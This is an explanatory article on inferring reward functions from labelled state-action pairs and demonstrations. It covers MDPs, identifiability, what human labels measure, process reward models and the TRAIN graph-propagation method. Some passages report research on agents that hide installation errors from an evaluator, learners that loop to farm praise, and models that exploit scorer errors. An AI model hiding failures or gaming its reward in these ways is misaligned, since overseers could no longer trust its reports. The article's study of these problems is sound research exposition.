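# Inferring a reward function from labelled state-action pairs

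## Rewards, labels and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) says that the reward function defines what the agent should do, while the learning algorithm determines how to do it.

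A reward function is easy to write for a board game, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. For most practical tasks, it is hard to write a rule that rewards the right thing and nothing else. A cleaning robot that earns a point for every bit of dirt it picks up can earn more by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again. People are often better at judging cases than at writing rules, which is a reason to infer the reward function from data. The data may be scores that people have given to particular actions in particular situations, which must then be extended to the much larger set that nobody scored. The data may also be a record of what a competent person did, from which inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

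In value learning, a machine learns from data what people value, instead of being given a written objective. Inferring a reward function is one contested way to attempt this.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the later they come.

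"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The same is true of the reward, so each state-action pair (a situation and one action taken in it) has its own reward and could in principle be labelled with it. *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) relies on this in TRAIN, a method that spreads known rewards across a graph of similar pairs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward depend on the next state as well, and r(s, a) is then the average reward over the possible next states.

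A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse it is to take action a than to follow the policy from the same state.

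For the best possible policy, with its values marked by a star, these quantities satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value, over next states s′, of the largest Q∗(s′, a′))

In words, a pair is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of carrying on as well as possible.

A world with two rooms, A and B, is enough to illustrate all of this. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "go" (to the other room), and both always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9. Staying in B earns a reward of 1, and every other state-action pair earns 0.

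An agent that stays in B forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From A, the best it can do is go to B at once. That step gives no reward and delays the 10 by one step, so A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting in A for one step first multiplies this by 0.9 again, giving 8.1. Leaving B is also worth 8.1, because the agent gets no reward for that step and arrives one step later in A, which is worth 9. So the best policy is to go when in A and stay when in B.

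| Pair | Reward r | Q∗ | Advantage under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| A, go | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B, go | 0 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

The columns do not match. Both actions in room A have a reward of 0, but one is right and the other is a mistake. The reward depends only on the state-action pair, while the advantage also depends on the policy. If an agent's policy is to stay wherever it is, for example, room A has a value of 0 and the advantage of going from A rises from 0 to 9, even though the rewards are the same.

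### What labels and demonstrations contain

A reward label is a number that a person or program has assigned to one state-action pair. For example, "(B, stay): 1" and "(A, stay): 0" are labels. A label records a judgement of the pair, whether or not a sensible person would ever take that action. A demonstration is a record of what someone did, such as "A, go; B, stay; B, stay", without any scores. To infer judgements from it, an analyst has to assume something about the demonstrator, for instance that she understood the task and picked the best action every time.

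Demonstrations are plentiful because people leave records of their choices all the time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions workers choosing between job offers, customers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. In each case the log contains states and actions but not the payoff the person was pursuing.

Demonstrations are also lopsided. Someone who walks straight to room B and stays there never produces the pair (B, go), so her record doesn't show how bad leaving would be. Robotics has this problem on a large scale. Open X-Embodiment, a pooled dataset of roughly a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, consists mostly of successes (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, *RoboReward*). Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, attribute this to imitation learning, whose practitioners want expert behaviour and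 filter out the failures.

Tian and colleagues then tested how this affects models that predict reward from robot videos. One of the three models, ReWind, was trained on Open X-Embodiment with elapsed time as a proxy for doing well. Its target was t/T for frame t of a successful video with T frames, and zero for artificially spoiled videos. In one test video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, and the predicted rewards keep rising through the collision. On a larger set of real robot attempts scored by humans, the three models picked the better of two attempts 72–77% of the time for simple pick-and-place tasks and 52–62% of the time for tool use. Guessing would give 50%.

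The missing failures probably don't explain everything, because another of the three models is a general vision-language model that works from a prompt and wasn't specifically trained on robot demonstrations. Still, Tian and colleagues found that this model's rankings moved closer to human rankings when they added videos of real failures to its prompt, which is some evidence that the lack of bad examples matters.

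Some kinds of data are intermediate. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes annotations of single timesteps from annotations of whole episodes. If an annotator marks an episode as successful, something in it must have been good, but the mark does not show when. Lee and colleagues likewise give each episode a single progress score from 1 to 5. Such scores take less effort to collect than a number for every step, but they don't determine how to divide the credit among the steps.

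### Why most logs carry no rewards

Missing labels hurt most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past experience and does not act in the world while it learns. Levine and colleagues describe the record as a set of entries (s, a, s′, r), each containing a state, an action, the state that followed and the reward. Some earlier policy, possibly unknown, generated the record. Offline learning is useful in medicine or driving, where letting a half-trained agent experiment would be dangerous, but the agent can never try a different action to find out what would have happened.

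The definition assumes that r is available. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard methods need a reward for every transition. This is easy in a simulator, where a line of code computes the reward. A real robot arm logs camera images and joint positions, and a hospital logs measurements and treatments, but neither has an instrument that measures how good the last action was. Someone must score the log by hand or write a reward function and tune it by trial and error. Lee and colleagues describe reward functions tuned this way as complex and brittle.

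The size of the imbalance depends on the field. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. Generative models can propose billions of the estimated 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules, but confirming that a single molecule binds to its target and is not toxic takes weeks of laboratory work and costs thousands of dollars. The imbalance is milder for language models, where text is nearly free but human judgements of it are not.

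One response is to give up on rewards and copy the behaviour in the log, a technique known as behaviour cloning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) 

points out that cloning assumes an expert produced the data, whereas offline reinforcement learning can also make use of mediocre behaviour. Konyushkova and colleagues compared the two on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. The cloned policies reached between a third and two thirds of the score that offline reinforcement learning achieved with the true rewards. The cloned policies had only a few hundred demonstrations per task to learn from, against about 8,000 episodes for the others, so the contest was uneven. But most of those extra episodes are useless to an imitator, and rewards are what make them usable.

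The other response is to fill in the missing rewards. Konyushkova and colleagues infer a reward function from a small amount of supervision, use it to annotate the whole log, and then run an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. A much cruder option is to write zero wherever a label is missing, which Yu and colleagues found often works well. The two-room world shows why this can work and how it fails. If someone has labelled (B, stay), zeros complete the table correctly, since every other pair has zero reward. If the only label is on (A, stay), filling in zeros makes every reward in the table zero, so all policies look equally good. The choice of which pairs to label therefore matters a good deal. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the most useful labels are on pairs that lie along the best course of action or help the agent recover after straying from it.

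### What unlimited data would settle

An inferred reward function can be wrong because there was too little data, and collecting more will fix that. But more data won't help if other reward functions would always fit that kind of data as well as the correct one does. A reward function is recoverable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount would determine it, either exactly or up to a stated set of transformations.

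Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns the data that R would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. They also treat the use of the reward as a function g, which might return the best policy for R in some environment. The data suffice for that use if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), because every reward function that fits the data then leads to the same result.

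Labels do well by this standard if they cover every state-action pair and measure reward. Suppose that scorers label all four pairs in the two-room world repeatedly, and that their errors average out to zero. The average labels then converge on 0, 0, 1 and 0, which determines the reward function exactly. If the scorers never label (B, go), however, even a million labels on the other three pairs leave its reward undetermined. Inferring it then requires an assumption, such as the smoothness assumption that similar pairs have similar rewards. If the scorers grade each action by its advantage instead of its reward, unlimited labels converge on the last column of the table.

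Demonstrations leave more reward functions possible, even when they cover every state and the demonstrator never errs. An endless record of the best policy shows that she goes when in A and stays when in B. A reward of 1 for staying in B explains this, but so does a reward of 100, or a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treats this degeneracy as a key issue for the approach. How far one can narrow down the candidates depends on what one assumes about how the demonstrator chooses.

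Ng and Russell wanted the reward because they regarded it as a more robust and transferable definition of a task than the policy, in a remark quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Much of the leftover ambiguity would not matter if the aim were only to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the same two rooms, but it causes problems when the reward is transferred to a changed world. For example, a rival reward function might pay 1 for staying in B and also 1 for choosing "go" in A. Its best policy in the original world is the demonstrator's, so her record cannot rule it out. If the controls in room A are then crossed, "go" keeps the agent in A and "stay" takes it to B. Under the true reward, an agent in A should press "stay", which still earns a return of 9. Under the rival, pressing "go" forever returns 10, against 9 for moving to B and staying there, so the agent remains in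 A and earns a true return of zero.

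## What a reward label is taken to mean

Labelling every state-action pair determines the reward function only if the labels measure reward, and methods that learn from labels mostly assume this. Whether the labels measure reward depends on what people are doing when they assign a number to an action. If the labels measure something else, the graph in TRAIN spreads that instead, and collecting more labels won't reveal the mistake.

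### Drawing a curve

Scoring a robot video moment by moment is slow, so Cabi and colleagues at DeepMind used reward sketching, in which an annotator draws a curve for a whole episode, higher where the reward should be higher. Episodes in Konyushkova and colleagues' simulated tasks could last 400 timesteps, so a single curve can replace hundreds of separate judgements.

Nobody draws the curve precisely enough for its exact height to mean much. Konyushkova and colleagues explain that this is why Cabi and colleagues trained their reward model with a ranking loss, which penalises the model for putting two moments in the wrong order and ignores the exact values. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the size of the rewards, which can matter. Suppose an agent must choose between a smaller prize now and a prize of 10 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later prize is worth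 about 3.5 now. The agent should wait if the smaller prize is worth 1 and take it if it is worth 9, although the prize of 10 ranks higher in both cases.

The curve may also record progress towards the goal instead of reward. An annotator who watches an arm approach a block will be tempted to raise the curve as the arm gets closer. Progress resembles the value V(s) more than the reward r(s, a). If the curve reaches 0.9 just before the arm finishes, and finishing ends the episode with a final 1, an agent that maximises the discounted sum of these labels can do better by hovering. With a discount factor of 0.9, hovering forever returns 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while finishing immediately returns 1.

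### Grading the choice

Another natural reading of "score this action" is "was that the right thing to do?" A labeller who knows the best policy and grades every choice against it reports the advantage. Writing out the definition shows how this relates to the reward:

Adv∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V∗(s′)) − V∗(s)

In the two-room world, where A is worth 9 and B is worth 10, the labels come out as follows.

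| Pair | Reward r | Plus 0.9 × value of next room | Minus value of current room | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| A, go | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| B, go | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 |

The reward of 1 for staying in B doesn't appear in the labels and can't be recovered from them, because other reward functions produce the same four numbers. One of them gives 0.1 for staying in A, 1.9 for leaving A, 0.9 for staying in B and −1.9 for leaving B. Under that function, A is worth 10 and B is worth 9. An owner with these preferences would rather have the agent start in A than in B, the opposite of an owner with the original preferences, but their labels would be identical.

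Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied what happens when a learner treats such grades as rewards. If the grades are exact and complete, the best policy stays the same. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by always taking the top-scoring action. It doesn't need to look ahead, and the discount factor no longer matters. They point out that this is a case of potential shaping, with V∗(s) as the number attached to each state. In their simulations, Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, even learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, because the immediate score already contained the information it needed.

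This is reassuring if every pair has a label and the agent only needs to behave well in the original world, but less so if missing labels must be filled in. Zero is a modest guess for an unlabelled pair if labels are rewards, but it is the highest possible value if they are advantages. Suppose only (B, go) has no label. Filling in zero makes leaving B look as good as staying, so an agent can move between the rooms forever, getting the highest possible total from the labels but a true return of zero.

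Errors in the scores cause a different problem. Knox and colleagues studied a learner that sees only simulated preferences between short segments of behaviour, not scores on single pairs. When the two segments have the same length, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the comparison, so the data leave that constant undetermined. The constant matters when a task can end. If every score is 0.1 too high, an agent can gain reward by going round in circles and will never finish. If every score is 0.1 too low, each step carries a penalty and the agent will try to end the task, even when it should continue.

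In 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the learned scores as rewards with one that simply took the top-scoring action. The agents performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the agent could find a loop with a positive total score. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task with zero reward reduced the drift but did not remove it. An annotator who scores single pairs can introduce the same bias without noticing if she scores an unremarkable step as "slightly good" instead of 0.

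Advantage labels also transfer poorly when the dynamics change. If the controls in room A are crossed, as in the earlier example, "go" still has a higher label than "stay", so an agent that treats the old labels as rewards never reaches B.

There is some evidence that people judge this way. Knox and colleagues give an example of two clips from a task where every step has a reward of −1. Both clips last two steps, so each has a total reward of −2, but one follows the best route and the other sets the agent back by a total of 4. Most people would surely prefer the first, even though the total rewards are equal. An earlier study from the same group, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that summed advantages described real people's preferences better than summed rewards did. Those people were comparing segments, and a person asked to score a single frame might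 behave differently, but it would be odd if they stopped looking ahead.

### Feedback as teaching

An annotator who grades against the best policy at least gives the same pair the same label every time. People who are training a learner often don't, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, responding to each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, so all participants saw the same first action in the same state.

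Participants gave that step an average label of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had already been passable, and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the first group saw an improvement, so the sign of the label depended on the learner's history.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback of this kind resembles the advantage over the learner's current policy. In the two-room world, such a trainer would give (A, go) a 9 if the agent otherwise always stays put, and a 0 once it has learned the best policy. This would also explain why trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Tiredness could also explain the decline, but not a change of sign. Pooling labels from different stages of training makes each pair's average depend on how competent the learners were.

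TAMER, a system for learning from human trainers, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of the reward for the latest state-action pair, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. If the trainer stops praising an action because the agent has mastered it, TAMER can treat the missing praise as evidence that the action has become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues report one case in which TAMER unlearned a behaviour on a real robot. Their own later algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly and stores no reward function, so the policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback.

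Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked what teachers expect a learner to do with their feedback. A teacher might expect the learner to try to maximise treats, or to interpret a treat as a message that means "yes, that's right". These interpretations lead to different behaviour when the learner can repeat rewarded steps in a loop. If a dog gets a biscuit for each step towards the house and no large penalty for walking back, it will walk back and forth indefinitely if it is trying to maximise biscuits, but will go inside if it interprets them as messages.

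The experiments used a grid of nine tiles, with a path from the bottom left to a house in the top right and a garden that the dog should avoid. In the first experiment, 39 participants rated all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. Ho and colleagues also asked them which combinations of scolding and praise a dog would find rewarding overall. Judged by these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating. One six-step circuit through the path and the garden earned a total of +1.20 on average, when the highest possible rating for a single move was +1.

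Participants made loops in different ways. Fifteen mostly marked moves as correct or incorrect. Another 16 judged whether the tile was allowed, so they praised a dog for walking along the path even when it was heading away from the house. The second group's labels are closer to an ordinary reward function because they mark which situations are acceptable, but an agent that maximised them would still never enter the house.

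In a further experiment, participants trained learning algorithms interactively, with 180 people in each of three versions. Some algorithms maximised the feedback, and others inferred from it which behaviour the teacher wanted. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path. The algorithms that inferred the teacher's intention also learned to enter the house, while the maximisers tended to move back and forth to collect more praise. Participants did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps, even though they could see the learner exploiting them. Ho and colleagues observe that algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally worse at learning what participants were trying to teach.

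These results don't show that every reward label has this problem. The loops weakened as learners improved. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the total for the six-step circuit was no longer distinguishable from zero, although the correct intermediate steps still received about 0.43 each. All the participants also knew they were teaching. Someone who scores a finished log of robot videos has no learner to encourage, and may come closer to reporting how good each moment was. The wording of the instructions probably matters a great deal here, but the experiments didn't vary it.

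If labels indicate whether an action is correct, a learner can treat them as votes. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) covers one such method, Advise, which assumes that each piece of feedback is right with some probability C. Suppose that C is 0.8 and that an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand. After three approvals and no disapprovals, the odds that the action is right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. The method tolerates mistaken labels and cannot create loops of actions that the learner repeats to collect reward, but it outputs a policy and does not estimate how much any action is worth.

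Another option is an algorithm that works whichever meaning the trainer gives the labels. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses COACH under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, whether the action matches the desired policy, and the advantage. The original algorithm may miss the best policy, but a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three. Again, the guarantee concerns behaviour. Since E-COACH works with any of the three meanings, it does not need to identify which one the trainer intended, and so does not recover the reward.

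### Labellers with an incomplete picture

Suppose that a labeller intends to report the reward but watches the two-room world through a camera that can't tell the rooms apart. When she sees the agent stay put, she thinks it equally likely to be in A or B, so she labels both "stay" pairs 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. She labels both "go" pairs 0. An agent in A that maximises these labels stays there, because the labels add up to 5 if it stays and only 4.5 if it moves to B, but the true return from staying in A is 0.

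*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for human comparisons of whole episodes, where the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In its main example, an agent installs software on a computer and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can run a command in a way that hides any error messages. If the log doesn't mention a certain package, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it or tried and hid the failure. An evaluator who rarely suspects the second possibility will rate a hidden failure above a visible one, and training on her judgements teaches the agent to hide errors.

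An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on long, detailed messages that the evaluator would rather not read. If she assumes that the lack of a trace means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to turn on the messages anyway. Lang and colleagues call the failure in the first example deceptive inflation and this one overjustification. They prove that if what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened, at least one of these failures must occur when a policy that only looks best to her replaces one that is best.

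Modelling what the labeller believes can correct for her blind spots only as far as the feedback contains the missing information. In the camera example, even if the learner knows exactly how uncertain the labeller is, it can infer from a label of 0.5 only that the rewards for staying in A and staying in B average 0.5. They could be 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 0.5 each.

Lang and colleagues derive the general form of this ambiguity and test the correction in four small simulated cases. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. The corrected version found it in three, although they attribute one of those to luck because the feedback was not enough to determine the answer. They also show that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

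A labeller who sees everything can still be wrong about what will happen next. Such errors corrupt advantage labels, which depend on forecasts, but not labels that report immediate reward. For example, a labeller who wrongly believes that the controls in room A are swapped, so that "stay" leads to B, gives "stay" a 0 and "go" a −0.9. A learner that knows the real layout, and assumes that she does too, will conclude that she wants it to remain in A.

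Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make this argument with the example of a robot looking for treasure, and propose a way to separate goals from beliefs. They suppose that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the reward collected plus their estimate of what the final state is worth. The learner then fits both a reward r(s, a) and the person's value estimate V(s), so that any mistaken forecasts are attributed to V. In chess, capturing the queen would raise V without becoming a goal in itself. Their proof requires that a reward function can express the person's preferences over complete futures, and that her judgements of partial ones fit some consistent set of beliefs about what will happen next. The method also needs choices between stretches of behaviour, since a single score combines r and V.

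### When the right number depends on the past

Sometimes no correct r(s, a) exists, unlike in the cases so far, where there was one even if the labels didn't match it. Suppose an agent should fetch a parcel from room B once, and the state records only which room the agent is in. Going from A to B is useful only the first time. A labeller who sees the pair (A, go) with no history can't give it a correct score, and averaging many labels gives a score that is wrong both times.

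The usual fix is to include the relevant history in the state. One extra bit recording whether the agent has already fetched the parcel turns two rooms into four states and makes it possible to express both judgements. But ten such bits multiply the number of states by 1,024, and somebody must label the larger set or find a way to extend the labels across it. The designer also has to know in advance which parts of the past people will care about.

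A reward function on the existing states also can't express some preferences in which no single judgement refers to the past. Suppose the owner of the two-room world wants the agent to adopt one room as its base, and doesn't mind which. The two acceptable policies are "always end up in A" and "always end up in B". For both to be optimal, staying and going must both be optimal in A, and likewise in B. But then every combination of those actions is optimal, including moving back and forth forever, so no choice of four rewards makes only the two acceptable policies optimal.

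*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proves that for each kind there are tasks that no Markov reward function captures. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function for a given task and environment or establish that there isn't one. Because some tasks can't be captured this way, a complete and consistent set of labels can still describe a task that nobody wanted.

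### Scoring steps of reasoning

Language models that solve problems in writing are a large practical application of labelled state-action pairs. The state is the problem together with the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. A process reward model is trained to score each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. The step labels come from two main sources, and what they measure depends on the source.

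One source is human judgement of whether a step is correct. The best-known collection is PRM800K, about 800,000 such labels that OpenAI researchers released in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al.). Their process reward model chose among 1,860 attempted solutions to each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems. It picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model.

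Correctness labels aren't rewards in the strict sense. A step that restates the problem, for example, is correct but doesn't advance the solution. If each correct step earned a point, a model could raise its score by adding such steps. Lightman and colleagues avoided this by scoring a solution as the product of the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Extra steps can never raise this product, and twenty steps at 0.95 each lower it to about 0.36.

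Human labels are expensive, so the other source of labels uses sampling instead. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. The true reward in this set-up is 0 for every step until the final answer, which earns 1 if it is right. The 0.75 therefore estimates value, the expected return when that particular model continues from that step.

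Like the trainer's feedback, this label depends on a policy, here that of the model that continues from the step. A stronger model might succeed from the same step seven times out of eight and a weaker one twice. A mistaken step scores well if the model tends to correct the error or if a second error cancels it. A sound step scores badly if it leads to an argument the model can't finish.

Adding up such scores as if they were rewards would also repeat the loitering problem, since eight harmless steps at 0.75 total 6 and four total only 3. Rewarding each step by the change in the success rate avoids this. A step that raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.75 gets 0.25, and a padding step that leaves the rate unchanged gets 0. This change estimates the step's advantage.

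The difference between value and correctness affects results. In a 2025 paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhenru Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared models trained on labels from different sources. Models trained on labels from sampled continuations were worse at locating errors than models trained on human labels, although the human-labelled set was smaller. Models trained on labels from a language model judge fell in between.

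On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, a model trained with the sampling method from the earlier Math-Shepherd project scored 31.5 out of 100, and one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The two started from different base models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the labels. The team's own model of similar size scored 73.5 after training only on examples where sampling and the language-model judge agreed on the location of the error.

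DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave up on process reward models, which score each step of a solution, while developing its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. According to its report, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling does not scale. DeepSeek also found that the model being trained tends to exploit the scorer's errors, and that retraining the scorer to prevent this takes extra resources. It relied mainly on automatic checks of the final answer for R1's mathematics training. DeepSeek still considers process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions.

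## How a graph spreads rewards to unlabelled pairs

Most of the state-action pairs in a log have no label. TRAIN gives each unlabelled pair a weighted average of the rewards of all the other pairs, with more weight on those that resemble it. Most of those other pairs are also unlabelled, so the method has to find all the missing rewards together.

Qu and colleagues call this transductive inference, which means going from the labelled cases to a particular set of unlabelled ones without producing a general rule. The output is one reward for each pair in the log. It doesn't cover pairs outside the log, but an offline algorithm only needs rewards for the logged ones.

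### From distances to weights

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them. In TRAIN, each state-action pair is a node linked to every other node. The weight of a link controls how much the reward at one end influences the reward at the other.

The weights depend on how far apart two pairs are. A robot's state is usually a long list of measurements, and the reward may depend on only a few of them, so a single distance over the whole list can be misleading. Qu and colleagues therefore split states and actions into parts. In one task, where a simulated humanoid has to run, the state has six parts: joint angles, torso height, positions of the hands and feet, torso orientation, velocity of the centre of mass, and a general velocity measure. The action consists of the torques at the joints. When the state is a set of camera images, each image is one part.

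With M state parts and N action parts, comparing pair i with pair j gives a list of M + N distances, ℓ(i, j). A function f with adjustable parameters Θ turns this list into one number, which can be thought of as a combined distance. (Qu and colleagues call f a "reward shaping function", but it has nothing to do with potential shaping.) The weight that node i puts on node j is then

W(i, j) = exp(−f(ℓ(i, j))) / (the sum of exp(−f(ℓ(i, k))) over all nodes k other than i)

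The exponential makes influence fall off quickly. It equals 1 at a combined distance of 0, about 0.37 at 1 and about 0.05 at 3. Each node's weight on itself is 0, and dividing by the sum makes its weights on the other nodes add up to 1.

Suppose a log has four pairs. L1 is labelled 0, L2 is labelled 1, and U1 and U2 are unlabelled. The combined distances are as follows.

| Link | Combined distance f | exp(−f) |
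|---|---|---|
| U1 and L1 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| U1 and L2 | 2.30 | 0.1 |
| U1 and U2 | 1.20 | 0.3 |
| U2 and L1 | 2.59 | 0.075 |
| U2 and L2 | 0.98 | 0.375 |

The three values for U1 add up to 1, so its weights are 0.6 on L1, 0.1 on L2 and 0.3 on U2. The three values for U2 add up to 0.75, and dividing each by 0.75 gives weights of 0.1 on L1, 0.5 on L2 and 0.4 on U1. U1 and U2 give each other different weights, although the distance is the same, because U2 is less close to its neighbours overall and its values are therefore divided by a smaller total.

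### Learning which differences matter

The parameters Θ determine which distances count. To choose them, Qu and colleagues hide each labelled reward in turn and predict it from the other labelled pairs. The prediction for pair l is

ξ(l) = the sum of W(l, k) × r(k) over all labelled pairs k other than l

and the training objective is half the average squared error:

H = 1/(2Z_L) × the sum of (ξ(l) − r(l))² over all labelled pairs

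Here Z_L is the number of labelled pairs. No formula gives the best Θ directly, so the method uses gradient descent, which changes Θ in small steps that reduce H. It can stop at a local optimum, where no small change reduces H but a large one might.

For example, a walking robot's log might contain four labelled moments, one for each combination of fast or slow movement and raised or lowered arm. The fast moments have a reward of 1 and the slow ones 0. The speed distance between two moments is 0 if their speeds match and 1 if they don't, and the arm distance works the same way. Let f be θ₁ × (speed distance) + θ₂ × (arm distance).

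If θ₁ and θ₂ are both 1, speed and arm position count equally. The prediction for a fast moment is only 0.42, because the method gives as much weight to a slow moment with the same arm position as to the other fast moment. With θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 0, the prediction rises to 0.91 and the objective H falls from about 0.167 to 0.004, so gradient descent moves towards weights that ignore the arm.

The gradient in Qu and colleagues' appendix corresponds to a simpler f than this one. That f has a single parameter, which multiplies the total distance between states and actions before squaring. One parameter can set how quickly influence fades with distance, but making speed matter more than arm position takes at least one parameter per part.

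During training, the weights have to add up to 1 over the labelled pairs alone, which is also what the appendix's gradient implies. If they added up to 1 over all nodes and only 10% of the nodes had labels, the weights on labelled nodes would add up to about 0.1, and the predictions would be about a tenth of the right size. Qu and colleagues leave unlabelled pairs out of the objective because there are so many of them that they could dominate it.

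### Spreading the rewards

Once f is fixed, the rewards can spread. Write R_L for the list of known rewards and R_U for the list of unknown ones. W_UL contains the weights that unlabelled nodes put on labelled nodes, and W_UU contains the weights that unlabelled nodes put on each other. TRAIN repeats the update

R_U ← W_UU R_U + W_UL R_L

In words, every unlabelled node takes the weighted average of the current rewards of all the other nodes, while the labelled nodes keep their labels. In the four-node example this means

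new U1 = 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × U2 = 0.1 + 0.3 × U2

new U2 = 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × U1 = 0.5 + 0.4 × U1

Starting both at zero gives the following values.

| Round | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.262 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.280 | 0.605 |
| 5 | 0.281 | 0.612 |
| Limit | 0.284 | 0.614 |

The limit is the pair of values that the update leaves unchanged. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U1 = 0.25 + 0.12 × U1, so U1 = 0.25/0.88 ≈ 0.284, and U2 follows. For any number of nodes, the solution is

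R_U = (I − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL R_L

where I is the identity matrix. The starting values make no difference. If U1 and U2 had both started at 100, they would have reached the same limit, since every two rounds reduce the remaining error to 12% of what it was.

The link between the two unlabelled pairs, U1 and U2, pulls their rewards a good deal closer together. If they drew only on their labelled neighbours, with the weights in the same proportions, U1 would get 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14 and U2 would get 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The graph adds this pull to an ordinary weighted average of labelled examples, and it only helps if the true rewards of U1 and U2 are similar.

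Qu and colleagues' proof that the updates converge needs a small correction. They argue that repeated multiplication by W_UU shrinks the starting values to zero because every entry of W_UU is less than 1, but that condition isn't sufficient. If three unlabelled nodes each put a weight of 0.5 on each of the other two, every entry is less than 1, yet the values converge to the average of their starting values.

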